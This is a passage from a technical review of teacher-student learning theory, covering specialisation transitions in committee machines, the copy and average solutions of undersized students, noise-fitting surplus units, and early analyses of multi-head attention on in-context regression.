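The student can specialise through a continuous or a discontinuous transition. In a continuous transition, the difference between a student unit's overlaps with the teacher units grows from zero as the number of examples $P$ passes a threshold, and the error curve has a kink there. In a discontinuous transition, a specialised state appears some distance away from the unspecialised one, and the equilibrium error jumps down when the specialised state's free energy becomes the lower of the two. The unspecialised state can remain a local minimum of the free energy beyond this point. Since the student has $Kd$ weights, the thresholds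 below are in examples per weight, $\rho=P/(Kd)$.

### Committees that vote by majority

Schwarze and Hertz (1992), in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning Large Committee Machine*, analysed networks whose hidden units output +1 or −1 and whose final output is the majority vote. With few examples per weight, the student misclassifies about 20.6 per cent of new inputs, and each of its units overlaps weakly and equally with all the teacher's units. With more examples, a discontinuous transition leads to a specialised state. The unspecialised state remains a local minimum however large the training set is, and the time noisy training needs to leave it grows exponentially with the input dimension.

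When each hidden unit receives a separate share of the inputs, swapping two units changes the output, so the student has no permutation symmetry. Schwarze and Hertz found that, with continuous weights, the error of this network falls smoothly as the number of examples grows, without any transition. This suggests that permutation symmetry causes the transition in the first architecture.

Their calculation for the fully connected network used the annealed approximation, which replaces the average of $\ln Z$ over training sets by the logarithm of the average $Z$. This is exact only at high temperature. At lower temperatures, physicists use the replica method, which starts from the identity

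$$\langle\ln Z\rangle=\frac{\partial}{\partial n}\langle Z^n\rangle\Big|_{n=0}.$$

For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ describes $n$ copies, or replicas, of the student, all trained on the same examples. After averaging over the examples, the result depends only on the overlaps of the copies with each other and with the teacher. Theorists usually assume that all copies are alike, solve the problem for general $n$, and let $n$ go to zero. Neither the assumption nor the last step has a general proof. However, Gabrié and colleagues report that in 2018 Aubin and co-workers rigorously derived the specialisation transition for a committee with a few units whose student knows the teacher's statistics.

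In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz used the replica method to confirm the jump and the persistence of the unspecialised state, although the thresholds moved considerably. They also ran ordinary backpropagation 50 times on a smooth network with three hidden units and 45 inputs. The average error fell gradually as the training set grew, but it combined runs that got trapped in the unspecialised state with runs that came close to the teacher.

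### Two units, and three or more

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, studied erf units, the kind in Saad and Solla's model. They fixed the lengths of the student vectors and divided the output by $\sqrt K$. They let the temperature and the training set grow together, so that only the product $\beta\rho$ matters. In this high-temperature limit the training loss equals the population loss and the free energy above is exact, so the theory can't describe a student that fits chance patterns in a small sample.

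The table gives their thresholds and the ReLU thresholds that Oostwal, Straat and Biehl computed in the same limit in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019). Only the pattern within each activation function matters, because rescaling the function changes the thresholds.

| Units | $\beta\rho$ at which a specialised state appears | Specialised state has the lowest free energy from | Unspecialised state stops being a local minimum at |
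|---|---|---|---|
| erf, $K=2$ | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| erf, $K=5$ | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| erf, large $K$ | 61.0 | 69.1 | $4\pi K$ |
| ReLU, $K=2$ | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| ReLU, $K=10$ | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| ReLU, large $K$ | $2\pi$ | $2\pi$ | $2\pi$ |

The transition to specialisation is continuous for two erf units and discontinuous for three or more. Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference to a symmetry that exists only with two units. Let $R$ be a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and $S$ its overlap with each of the others. With two units, exchanging $R$ and $S$ only relabels the teacher's units, so the free energy does not depend on the sign of $R-S$. With three or more, each unit of a student with $R<S$ overlaps less with one teacher unit than with all the rest, and the student computes a different function from one with $R>S$.

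The persistence of the unspecialised state is easiest to see for large $K$, where the free energy per unit depends only on $\Delta=R-S$. It is $\beta\rho\,\epsilon(\Delta)-\tfrac12\ln(1-\Delta^2)$, and the entropy term costs about $\Delta^2/2$ when $\Delta$ is small. For erf, the error falls by only

$$\epsilon(0)-\epsilon(\Delta)\approx\frac{\Delta^3}{24\pi}.$$

For a small enough $\Delta$, a cubic gain is smaller than a quadratic penalty for any number of examples, so a slight specialisation raises the free energy and only a large one lowers it. At the transition, $\Delta$ jumps from zero to about 0.75, and the error drops by about 40 per cent.

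When $K$ is finite, all units share overlaps of size $1/K$, which add a small quadratic gain of $\Delta^2/(8\pi K)$. This gain exceeds the entropy cost only when $\beta\rho$ passes $4\pi K$. For 100 units, a specialised student has the lower free energy once $\beta\rho$ reaches about 69, but the unspecialised state remains locally stable until $\beta\rho$ reaches about 1,260. In general, the unspecialised state loses stability at a total of $4\pi K^2d/\beta$ examples. This number grows as $K^2$, like the rough estimate for the plateau in online training, in both cases because the shared overlap shrinks as $K$ grows.

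Oostwal and colleagues corrected one detail of the 1998 account. When the unspecialised state of an erf student loses its stability, a state with $R<S$ replaces it. This state also generalises poorly and persists for any larger training set, so a student trapped in it can't escape through more data alone.

### Equilibrium states and practical training

The theory assumes thermal equilibrium, which practical training does not wait for, so it needed a test against ordinary gradient descent. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1999), in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, first extended it to any temperature, using the replica method for large committees of erf units. The unspecialised student has an error of $1/3-1/\pi$, about 0.015, at every temperature and every ratio $\rho$ of examples to weights. This is 4.5 per cent of the untrained error, the same as on the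 online plateau with many units. The transition to specialisation is again discontinuous, and the unspecialised state stays locally stable however large $\rho$ becomes. At zero temperature the error jumps to zero at $\rho=1$. Ahr and colleagues connect this with the network's smooth output, which makes each noise-free example an equation that the weights have to satisfy.

They then trained a student with 10 hidden units and 150 inputs on 7,500 examples, or $\rho=5$, picking one stored example at random for each step. Training passed through plateaus, as in online learning. On these plateaus, the pairs of training and test error were close to the curve that the equilibrium theory predicts, on either the specialised or the unspecialised branch. They argue that an algorithm's plateaus will match the theory if it reaches all weight settings with the same training error equally often, even if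 it doesn't produce the equilibrium distribution.

The agreement held for small learning rates and broke down above a rate of about 2, where training tended to produce students with strongly correlated units. Ahr and colleagues found no way to convert a learning rate into a temperature. The theory can therefore predict what a plateau looks like but not how many examples gradient descent needs to leave it.

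### ReLU units

For a large ReLU committee the small-$\Delta$ gain is quadratic:

$$\epsilon(0)-\epsilon(\Delta)\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{4\pi}.$$

The reduction in energy from specialising overtakes the entropy cost of $\Delta^2/2$ at $\beta\rho=2\pi$, the value in the table. Above this value even a slight specialisation lowers the free energy, so the transition is continuous and the unspecialised state becomes unstable at that point. Oostwal and colleagues found this for every number of ReLU units they examined.

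They also found two specialised states above the threshold. In one, each student unit points along its teacher unit. In the other, it points the opposite way, as some ReLU units do in online training, but the error is nearly as low. A reversed unit differs from its teacher unit only by a linear term, because $\max(0,x)=x+\max(0,-x)$, and the weak overlaps of all the other units can together supply that term. For large $K$ the two states have the same error. At finite $K$, only the aligned state reaches zero error as the training set grows. Simulations with four units and 50 inputs, at a moderate temperature, produced both states, depending on which one the starting weights slightly favoured. A ReLU student that ends in the reversed state therefore has only slightly higher error, whereas an erf student that fails to specialise keeps a clearly higher error.

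Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, removed the restriction to high temperature. Their replica calculation for large $K$ gives the threshold

$$\rho_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2},$$

which reproduces $2\pi$ at high temperature and falls to about 0.57 examples per weight at zero temperature. The transition is continuous throughout. The calculation assumes that all replicas are alike and that all units specialise equally, and Afanah and Rosenow did not test whether the first assumption is stable.

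Another replica calculation disagrees with Afanah and Rosenow's near zero temperature. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues let the lengths of the student vectors vary and added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For ReLU they found a continuous transition at $\beta=10$ but a discontinuous one at low temperatures. For erf the transition was discontinuous at every temperature they tried. Treating the vector lengths differently may explain part of the disagreement. Afanah and Rosenow's formulas also do not rule out a different result near zero temperature, because the rate at which specialisation grows above their threshold shrinks to zero as the temperature does. The case for a continuous ReLU transition is therefore strong at moderate and high temperatures but weak at zero temperature,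 the limit closest to ordinary gradient descent.

### When gradient descent misses the specialised state

Random starting weights overlap about equally with all teacher units, so training begins near the unspecialised state. If that state is a local minimum, a larger training set can make specialisation optimal without giving the student a downhill path to it.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues measured the delay with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs, or 5,000 weights. With noise-free labels, the best possible student has zero error from one example per weight ($\rho=1$, or 5,000 examples). Gradient descent from random weights needed about 11,500 examples to reach the specialised state for ReLU and 12,500 for erf. Noisy training that started near the teacher's weights stayed specialised with far fewer examples, so the specialised state existed but training from random weights did not find it. The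 results use only one dataset per activation function, so the size of the delay is less certain than its existence.

Below the transition, at low temperature, the students in this experiment had entered what Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call a memorisation state, in which students trained separately on the same data resemble each other but not the teacher. Strong weight decay prevents memorisation, but it also prevents specialisation. The best weight decay is therefore strong while there are too few examples for the students to specialise, then drops abruptly once there are enough, though not so far that memorisation returns.

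*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts that networks as wide as their input also specialise only above a threshold number of examples, below which the distribution of the teacher's weights hardly matters. With a purely quadratic activation, the transition occurs only if the weights take discrete values, which fits the fact that such a network's outputs determine its weight vectors only up to a rotation. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds no transition for one of three activation functions, a continuous transition for another and a discontinuous one for the third.

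In these wide networks the equilibrium threshold is proportional to the number of weights, so it grows like $K^2$ when width and input dimension grow together. Zhou and colleagues' estimate for one-pass training grows faster, roughly like $K^3$ for tanh and erf and $K^4$ for ReLU. As the network grows, the gap therefore widens between the number of examples at which specialisation becomes optimal and the number needed for one-pass training. Part of this gap may arise because one-pass training uses each example only once.

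## Students larger or smaller than the teacher: copying, sharing and averaging (1995 to 2026)

In the specialised states described so far, each student unit has usually matched a different teacher unit. A student with fewer units than its teacher must leave some teacher units unmatched, and a student with more has units left over. As before, the student has $K$ units and the teacher has $M$. In most of the work below, the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

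### Fewer student units than teacher units

Saad and Solla treated the smaller student in the same 1995 paper as the equal-sized one, again with erf units and output weights fixed at 1. Training begins in the familiar way. The student units become alike and overlap equally with every teacher unit, at values that depend on both sizes:

$$Q^*=C^*=\frac{M}{K^2-M+\sqrt{M^2+K^2(K^2-1)}},\qquad R^*=\sqrt{\frac{Q^*}{M}} .$$

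A smaller student makes up for its missing units with longer weight vectors. With a four-unit teacher, their squared length on the plateau is 0.14 for a four-unit student and 0.76 for a two-unit student.

The student units then separate, and each moves towards a different teacher unit. Three overlaps describe the result: $R$ with the unit's own teacher unit, $S$ with a teacher unit that another student unit follows, and $U$ with a teacher unit that no student unit follows. Saad and Solla could not solve for the end point exactly, but their numerical results agree closely with

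$$R^*=1-\frac{6\sqrt3-3}{8}\,\frac{M-K}{K^2}\Big(1-\frac1K\Big),\quad S^*=\Big(1-\frac{\sqrt3}{6}\Big)\frac{M-K}{K^3},\quad U^*=\frac1K\Big(1-\frac1{2K^2}\Big).$$

With ten student units and twelve teacher units, each student unit nearly copies one teacher unit, with an overlap of about 0.98. Its overlap is about 0.001 with each of the nine teacher units copied by other student units, and about 0.1 (roughly $1/K$) with each of the two that no student unit copies.

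The value $1/K$ follows from how much of an erf unit's output is linear in the input. Several units can split a linear function between them in any proportions. If each of the $K$ student units adds $1/K$ of an unclaimed teacher unit's weight vector to its own, the pieces add up to the whole vector and the student reproduces the linear part of that teacher unit. The student therefore specialises on $K$ teacher units and shares the linear parts of the rest among all its units.

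The remaining error is

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{1}{24\pi}\,\frac{M-K}{K^2}\Big[4K^2(\pi-3)+4K(2\sqrt3-3)+1\Big],$$

which grows in proportion to the number of missing units, $M-K$. In the example with ten and twelve units it is about 0.02. If the student ignored the two unclaimed units altogether, the error would be 0.33. For large $K$ each missing unit costs about 0.0075, which is just the non-linear 4.5 per cent of that unit's output.

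Reaching these values requires very small steps at the end of training. A fixed learning rate leaves an extra error that is also proportional to $M-K$, so the rate has to fall once specialisation has begun. Saad and Solla found that, among power-law schedules, the error decays fastest when the rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of further examples.

### Copying some teacher units and averaging the rest

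An erf unit with output weight 1 never outputs more than 1, so none of Saad and Solla's student units could replace several teacher units. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (2023), Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues also trained the output weights, using gradient flow on the population loss.

They first studied a student with a single unit. For erf, tanh, sigmoid, ReLU and some softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU), they proved that at any stationary point where this unit contributes to the output, its weight vector points along the sum of the teacher vectors or directly away from it. For erf and a teacher with $M$ units, the best such unit has squared length $1/(2M-1)$ and output weight $M$. Every unit of an equal-sized student has this same weight vector on the plateau, and the single unit's output weight of $M$ replaces the $M$ identical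 copies. Its loss therefore equals the plateau error of an equal-sized student, written $E(M)$ below, when the loss is defined with the same factor of one half as Saad and Solla's error.

Larger students can combine such solutions. The teacher's units are split into $K$ groups, and each student unit is the best single unit for one group. A student unit copies the teacher unit exactly if its group has only one member, and otherwise averages the group. Şimşek and colleagues call this a copy-average configuration. They prove that for erf units and a teacher with perpendicular unit vectors and output weights of 1, every such configuration is a stationary point of the loss.

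The proof uses two properties of erf. First, erf is odd, so units with perpendicular weight vectors have uncorrelated outputs, and changing one output weight does not affect how well the other groups fit. Second, an averaging erf unit matches the linear part of its group exactly. Only the linear part of a group's error could move the input weights of another group's student unit towards that group, and that part is zero. For activation functions that are not odd, the configurations are in general not stationary.

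The losses of the groups add up, so the best configuration is the division with the smallest total.

| Teacher units averaged by one student unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error $E$ | 0 | 0.0116 | 0.0203 | 0.0284 | 0.0362 | 0.0745 |

Adding a second teacher unit to a group raises the error by 0.0116, while adding a fifth raises it by only 0.0078. Moving a teacher unit from a small group to a large one therefore always lowers the error. For example, with two student units and four teacher units, two groups of two give an error of 0.0232, while one copy plus an average of three gives 0.0203. Repeating the move leads to the best copy-average configuration for any $K$, in which $K-1$ student units each copy one teacher unit and the last averages the remaining $M-K+1$. Its error is $E(M-K+1)$.

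This student recovers only part of the teacher, and which part is arbitrary. It has four units and copies three of the teacher's eight, which can be chosen in 56 ways. The 56 possible students have the same loss but compute different functions, unlike students that differ only in the order of their units.

A stationary point may be a saddle, or training may never reach it. To find out where training ends, Şimşek and colleagues ran gradient flow from 20 random starts for many pairs of student and teacher sizes. For students with 8, 12 and 16 units, the outcome depended on the ratio of student to teacher units.

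| $K/M$ | Where gradient flow ended | Arrangement with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| below about 0.46 | one average, all other units copying | one average |
| 0.46 to 0.6 | either arrangement, depending on the start | one average |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | every unit approximately copying | one average |
| above about 0.75 | every unit approximately copying | every unit copying |

When every student unit copies a teacher unit, it deviates slightly from the unit it follows. Saad and Solla found the same arrangement, but here the output weights can also adjust. Their formula gives a rough check on where copying and averaging should have equal loss. For 16 student units, copying has the lower error up to about 19 teacher units, and averaging does beyond that. The ratio of student to teacher units at this crossing is about 0.8, close to the observed 0.75. Trainable output weights should lower the ratio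 because they can only reduce the error of copying.

At ratios between 0.46 and 0.75, some or all of the runs ended at the worse of the two arrangements, so the random start can decide how well a small student does even when the loss has no noise and there is no finite sample to overfit. At high ratios, training avoids the average because the copy-average point is a saddle. Şimşek and colleagues found that this point changed from a minimum to a saddle when they increased $K$ while keeping $M-K$ at 1, 2 or 3.

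In runs that ended with an average, a student with two, four or eight units learned from a teacher with 64. The student units first approached the single-unit compromise together, as they do when the student and teacher are the same size. All but one then each moved to a different teacher unit. The last unit's overlaps with the copied teacher units became negative, while its overlaps with the others converged to a common value. The negative overlaps finally decayed to zero, leaving the student units perpendicular to each other.

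ReLU students behaved similarly but less cleanly. With four student units and five teacher units, every student unit in the lowest-loss solution copied a teacher unit. When the teacher had eight or 16 units, the lowest-loss solution was close to three student units copying and one averaging. The averaging unit kept a negative overlap with the copied teacher units. Some runs failed to converge, so these solutions are the best among the runs that did.

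Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that the copy-average solution is the global minimum for small enough $K/M$, but they prove only that it is the best solution in its family. They also suggest starting a compressed network from a copy-average configuration. Their theorems and experiments don't cover larger networks with correlated weight vectors or units of unequal importance, so this might not help in those cases.

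### Surplus units that fit noise

For students with more units than the teacher, the most detailed results come from Goldt and colleagues. Their proof of the overlap equations, mentioned earlier, covers any fixed $K$ and $M$. Let $m_\mu$ be the list of overlaps and output weights after $\mu$ examples, and $m(\alpha)$ the solution of the differential equations. Their theorem bounds the expected gap up to any fixed number $A$ of examples per input dimension:

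$$\max_{0\le\mu\le Ad}\ \mathbb E\,\big\|m_\mu-m(\mu/d)\big\|\le\frac{C(A)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The theorem assumes fresh Gaussian inputs and noise, finite learning rates, a fixed starting state, and an activation function that is bounded along with its first two derivatives. The proof shows that the average change in one training step differs from the equations' prediction by at most order $d^{-3/2}$, and that the random part of the change has variance of order $d^{-2}$. Over $Ad$ steps, each contributes an error of order $1/\sqrt d$.

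The theorem does not apply to ReLU, which is unbounded, although simulations with ReLU follow the same kind of equations. The theorem's constant $C(A)$ also depends on $A$, and a student with random starting weights needs a number of examples per input dimension that grows with $\log d$ to leave its plateau. The theorem for a fixed $A$ therefore does not cover the whole escape as $d$ grows.

Goldt and colleagues then added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the teacher's labels. With output weights fixed at 1, the equation for the student-student overlaps gains the term

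$$\eta^2\sigma^2\,\langle g'(a_i)\,g'(a_k)\rangle .$$

The noise makes every student vector fluctuate, including vectors that have no teacher unit to follow. Without noise, the spare erf units shrink to zero and the error vanishes. With noise, they keep moving around zero, and for small learning rates the final error is

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\Big[(K-M)+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Big].$$

This is the sum of the errors that $K$ separate units would have if each learned alone. A single unit whose teacher vector has squared length $T$ ends with an error of $\sigma^2\eta/(2\pi\sqrt{2T+1})$. A matched unit has $T=1$, which gives the factor $1/\sqrt3$. A spare unit has $T=0$, as if it were learning from a teacher unit with zero weights. A spare unit adds about 1.7 times as much error as a matched one, because the erf curve is steepest near zero and passes on more of the noise. A student with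 five units learning from two teacher units ends with about 3.6 times the error of a student with two units.

Goldt and colleagues tried to avoid this penalty with weight decay, but it did not help in any setting they tried. Averaging the gradient over several examples lowered the error, but a student the same size as the teacher still did best. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits left the result almost unchanged. If the learning rate falls as $1/K$, the error still rises with $K$ before it levels off, and training takes longer.

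The penalty for surplus units disappeared when the training set was small. In simulations with a four-unit teacher and repeated use of the same examples, a student of equal size did best with 50 examples per input dimension, but larger non-linear students did better with only four per dimension. The theory of training on fresh examples does not explain this reversal.

Surplus units also increase the error of ReLU students, but no unit becomes idle. In the earlier example with five student units and two teacher units, every student unit kept some overlap with the teacher. A ReLU unit's output doubles when its input weights double, so two units with weight vectors $\gamma w^*$ and $(1-\gamma)w^*$ can replace a unit with vector $w^*$ even if all output weights stay at 1. An erf unit cannot split this way because its output is not proportional to its weights. The simulated ReLU error still grew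 in proportion to $\eta\sigma^2(K-M)$, since the extra weights respond to the noise.

The error also grows with the number of student units $K$ when the units are linear and so cannot specialise. At small learning rates $\eta$ it is about $\eta\sigma^2K/4$, so a student with one unit does best whatever the size of the teacher. The extra error therefore comes from additional trainable weights that follow the noise, and does not depend on specialisation.

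### Several student units for each teacher unit

Surplus erf units can be useful if the student's output weights let several of them share one teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of a five-unit student on a two-unit teacher. Two student units specialised to one teacher unit, with overlaps of about 0.85, and the remaining three specialised to the second. The output weights in each group summed to approximately the output weight of its teacher unit.

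In this arrangement the final error falls as the student grows. For a teacher with a single unit of output weight $v^*$, the error at small learning rates is

$$\epsilon^*\approx\frac{\eta\,(\sigma v^*)^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K}.$$

Goldt and colleagues identify this arrangement as the denoising solution described earlier. But their calculation assumes that the student units within a group are identical, so their errors cannot cancel. The factor $1/K$ arises instead because each unit's training step is proportional to its output weight, so $K$ units that split one output weight take steps $K$ times smaller. In this calculation, a larger student therefore has the same benefit as a smaller learning rate.

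Large students did not always reach this arrangement. Some stayed for a long time on a plateau where the student units were divided unevenly among the teacher units. The error there was only slightly higher than at the denoising solution, so the gradient was small. For ReLU and linear students with both layers trained, the final error stayed constant as $K$ grew, possibly because these students do not specialise in the way the denoising solution requires.

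Training the output weights is not necessary for this kind of sharing. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, kept them fixed and changed only the scale of the outputs:

$$f_{\text{teacher}}=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}g(b_m),\qquad f_{\text{student}}=\frac{\sqrt M}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(a_k).$$

With $M$ teacher units and $K$ student units, this scaling makes each student unit count for $M/K$ of a teacher unit, so a student needs all its units to match the teacher exactly. When the teacher had two units and the student had four, two student units specialised to each teacher unit. Without the scaling, two student units would have matched the teacher and the other two would have shrunk to zero.

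With the scaling, the length of the student vectors on the plateau and the plateau error depend only on $M$, whereas in Saad and Solla's formula the vectors get shorter as $K$ increases. The plateau lasts longer by a factor of $K$, because each unit's gradient contains a factor $1/K$. When Richert and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to $K$, the learning curves for different student sizes collapsed onto one.

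After the plateau, however, an oversized student approaches the teacher much more slowly than a student of equal size, whose error falls exponentially with $\alpha$, the number of examples per input dimension. With two student units per teacher unit, the error falls only as $1/\alpha^2$.

If two student units that share a teacher unit deviate from it by $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, the first-order changes in their outputs cancel. The student's output then changes only by order $\lambda^2$, and the error only by order $\lambda^4$. The force that brings the two units back together is proportional to $\lambda^3$, so $d\lambda/d\alpha\propto-\lambda^3$ and $\lambda$ decays like $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The error therefore decays like $1/\alpha^2$. Richert and colleagues call such a direction, where the restoring force vanishes at first order, a soft mode. They derived the result for two teacher and four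 student units and confirmed it by solving the overlap equations numerically.

With noisy labels, the final error fell roughly as $1/K$ for students with two, four and six units. Goldt and colleagues had seen a similar fall in linear students whose outputs they divided by $K$, and explained it by the smaller effective learning rate. That explanation fits here too, and if it is correct, raising the learning rate with $K$ to shorten the plateau would also remove the reduction in error.

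### One learner or many, depending on the scale of the weights

In the cases above, the activation function and the treatment of the output weights largely determine whether units share a teacher unit. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) kept both fixed and found that changing the starting weights can also affect whether units share, even when the change does not alter what any unit initially computes.

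Write a student unit as $a\max(0,w\cdot x)$, with output weight $a$ and input weights $w$. Dividing $w$ by some positive number and multiplying $a$ by the same number leaves the unit's output unchanged on every input. The output depends only on the direction $s=w/\|w\|$ and the strength $q=a\|w\|$. What the rescaling does change is the imbalance

$$\delta=a^2-\|w\|^2 ,$$

and gradient flow keeps this number constant throughout training. If $e(x)$ is the student's error, student output minus teacher output, then a unit's strength and direction follow

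$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-\sqrt{\delta^2+4q^2}\;\big\langle e(x)\max(0,s\cdot x)\big\rangle,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=-\frac{a}{\|w\|}\,\big\langle e(x)\,\mathbf 1_{s\cdot x>0}\,x\big\rangle_{\perp},$$

where $\perp$ means the part perpendicular to $s$. The strength changes at a speed that depends on the size of the imbalance and not on its sign. The direction changes at a speed proportional to $a/\|w\|$, because the gradient on $w$ is proportional to $a$, and a step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one.

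A unit with strength $q=1/8$ and imbalance $\delta=32$ has an output weight of about 5.7 and an input vector of length 0.022. If $\delta=-32$, the two numbers are swapped. The two units have identical outputs, but for the same error the first rotates about 65,000 times faster. Wang proves that when a single student unit learns a single teacher unit and $D$ is large, the time to align is proportional to $1/D$ for $\delta=+D$ and to $D$ for $\delta=-D$.

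In Wang's main experiment, eight student units start with the same strength, 1/8, and the same direction, 45 degrees away from a single teacher unit. When all eight have $\delta=+32$, they stay identical, rotate onto the teacher unit together, and each keep a strength of 1/8. When one has $\delta=+32$ and the other seven have $\delta=-32$, the first aligns with the teacher unit and reaches a strength of 1, while the other seven fade to zero strength with their directions still about 45 degrees off. The two students compute the same function as each other at the start and at the end of training, although the first ends up using all eight units and the second only one.

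This is consistent with the rule that units with equal weights stay equal under gradient flow. The eight units in the second run have equal outputs but unequal weights, so the network's permutation symmetry does not force them to evolve identically.

Wang's Theorem 3.3 covers the second run in general, under these assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher is a single ReLU unit with direction $u$ and strength 1, and training is gradient flow on the population loss.
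- The student has $m\ge2$ units with the same starting direction, at an angle between zero and 60 degrees from $u$, and the same starting strength $1/m$.
- One unit has imbalance $+D$ and all the others have $-D$, where $D$ exceeds a threshold that grows with $m$.

The theorem states that the unit with $+D$ converges to the teacher unit, with strength 1 and direction $u$, and that the strength of every other unit tends to zero. After a time of at most order $1/D$, the loss decays exponentially at a rate proportional to $D$. From then on, each slower unit's direction moves a total distance of at most order $1/D^2$.

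The difficult part of the proof is showing that the early lead lasts. Slower units also rotate towards the teacher, but too little to take back a share, because the same error $e(x)$ drives every unit and shrinks exponentially once the fast unit has nearly matched the teacher. Near the solution, the slower units rotate at a speed of at most order $\text{loss}/D$. Since the loss decays at a rate proportional to $D$, the total remaining rotation is at most of order $1/D^2$.

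The slower units are then stuck in the wrong direction, and any strength they keep increases the error. Their strengths can still change quickly, so gradient flow reduces them to zero.

The argument could still fail if the fast unit rotated past the teacher's direction, so that its output and the leftover output of the slower units compensated for each other. Wang rules this out in the limit of large $D$, where the slower directions do not move, by showing that the flow has no such stationary point in the region it can reach. The bound on the starting angle ensures that training begins in this region. Wang then completes the proof by comparing this limit with finite $D$.

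In the original weights, when a unit loses its strength, its output weight goes to zero but its input vector keeps a length of about $\sqrt D$, or 5.7 in the experiment. A long input vector is therefore no evidence that a unit contributes to the output. In the spare erf units of Goldt and colleagues, by contrast, the output weights are fixed at 1 and the input weights shrink towards zero.

Wang also tested how much the result depends on its assumptions. A second theorem covers units that start out slightly different instead of identical. The $+D$ unit still reaches the teacher first, but proving that the others fade completely requires an extra condition on how distinct their directions are. A third theorem extends the full result to gradient descent with small steps. With finite training sets of 512 to 8,192 examples, the same unit won in all 20 runs at each size tested. Weight decay works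 against the effect because it shrinks the imbalance exponentially over time.

The theorem covers only one teacher unit, so it does not show how student units divide several. Wang tested this in experiments with eight student units, which started in different directions, and two teacher units, with strengths 1 and 0.8 and directions about 80 degrees apart. Two student units received imbalance $+D$ and the other six $-D$. When each of the two units with $+D$ started nearer a different teacher unit, they recovered both teacher units in all 20 runs, for $D$ equal to 16, 32 and 64. Giving $+D$ to a different pair changed which units learned the two features, even though every unit's starting output stayed the same.

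When both favoured units started nearer the first teacher unit, they recovered both teacher units in only 15 to 17 of the 20 runs, depending on $D$. In some of the other runs, both favoured units stayed close to the first teacher unit, and units with negative imbalance represented part of the second teacher unit.

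## The first analyses of how attention heads divide a task (2024 to 2025)

The overlap equations for hidden units rely on averages with closed forms. Such averages are much harder to compute for an attention head, because it applies a softmax to a whole sequence. The first task that theorists could solve with several heads was in-context linear regression. Each training sequence consists of $N$ examples, each with an input $x_n$ and an answer $y_n$, followed by a query $x_q$ whose answer the model has to predict. The answers follow a linear rule, $y_n=w\cdot x_n$, sometimes with added noise, and every sequence has a newly drawn $w$. Storing one rule in the weights therefore doesn't help, and the model has to learn how to work out the answer from the examples, as a language model does when a prompt contains a few solved cases.

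Sagitova and colleagues describe in-context linear regression as the first solvable setting for head specialisation. A single head can do this task fairly well by comparing the query with each example's input and averaging the answers, with more weight on similar examples. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the loss depends on only a few numbers per head. The setting has no teacher network with heads to recover, so researchers can only ask how the model's heads divide up the tasks or the directions in the data.

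### One head for each task

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, analysed one softmax attention layer with $H$ heads trained on a regression problem made up of $I$ tasks. Each answer has $I$ components, one per task, and task $i$ depends only on its own block of $d_i$ input coordinates. The data may also rotate the inputs and answers by fixed matrices, which changes nothing essential. Their simulation uses three tasks with ten coordinates each and sequences of 100 examples.

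Two numbers describe what head $h$ does for task $i$. The attention strength $\omega_{hi}$ sets how much the head compares the query with the examples on that task's coordinates, and the output strength $\mu_{hi}$ sets how much it contributes to that task's answer:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{h}\mu_{hi}\sum_{n}p_{hn}\,y_{ni},\qquad p_{hn}\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j\omega_{hj}\;x_n^{(j)}\!\cdot x_q^{(j)}\Big).$$

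Here $x^{(j)}$ is the block of coordinates that belongs to task $j$. A head's matrices contain far more than these numbers, so the reduction needs an assumption about the initial weights. Chen and colleagues start from weights they call decomposable, meaning that every matrix is diagonal in the coordinates that define the tasks, with equal entries within a task. They prove that gradient flow preserves this form, so the whole run follows what they call the spectral dynamics, a set of equations for the eigenvalues $\omega$ and $\mu$. The assumption removes part of the learning problem, because the initial weights already group the coordinates by task and training only has to determine which tasks each head handles.

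All attention strengths start at the same small value $\omega_0$, and the output strengths start small, positive and slightly different. Training then has three phases.

In the warm-up phase the loss hardly moves. In rescaled time, the strengths grow as

$$\frac{d\ln\omega_{hi}}{dt}\approx\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{d_e}}\,\mu_{hi},\qquad \frac{d\ln\mu_{hi}}{dt}\approx\lambda_id_i\Big[\omega_{hi}-\frac{\phi_i}{N}\sum_{h'}e^{S_{hh'}}\mu_{h'i}\Big],\qquad S_{hh'}=\sum_j d_j\,\omega_{hj}\,\omega_{h'j}.$$

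The signal strength of task $i$ is $\lambda_i$, the embedding dimension is $d_e$, and $\phi_i$ is one plus the task's noise-to-signal ratio. The sum over $h'$ is the interference between heads. While the attention strengths are small, every $S_{hh'}$ is close to zero, so the interference is nearly the same for all heads and cancels when we compare two of them. The $\omega$ of the head with the largest $\mu$ for a task therefore grows faster than those of the other heads, which makes its $\mu$ grow faster too and widens its lead.

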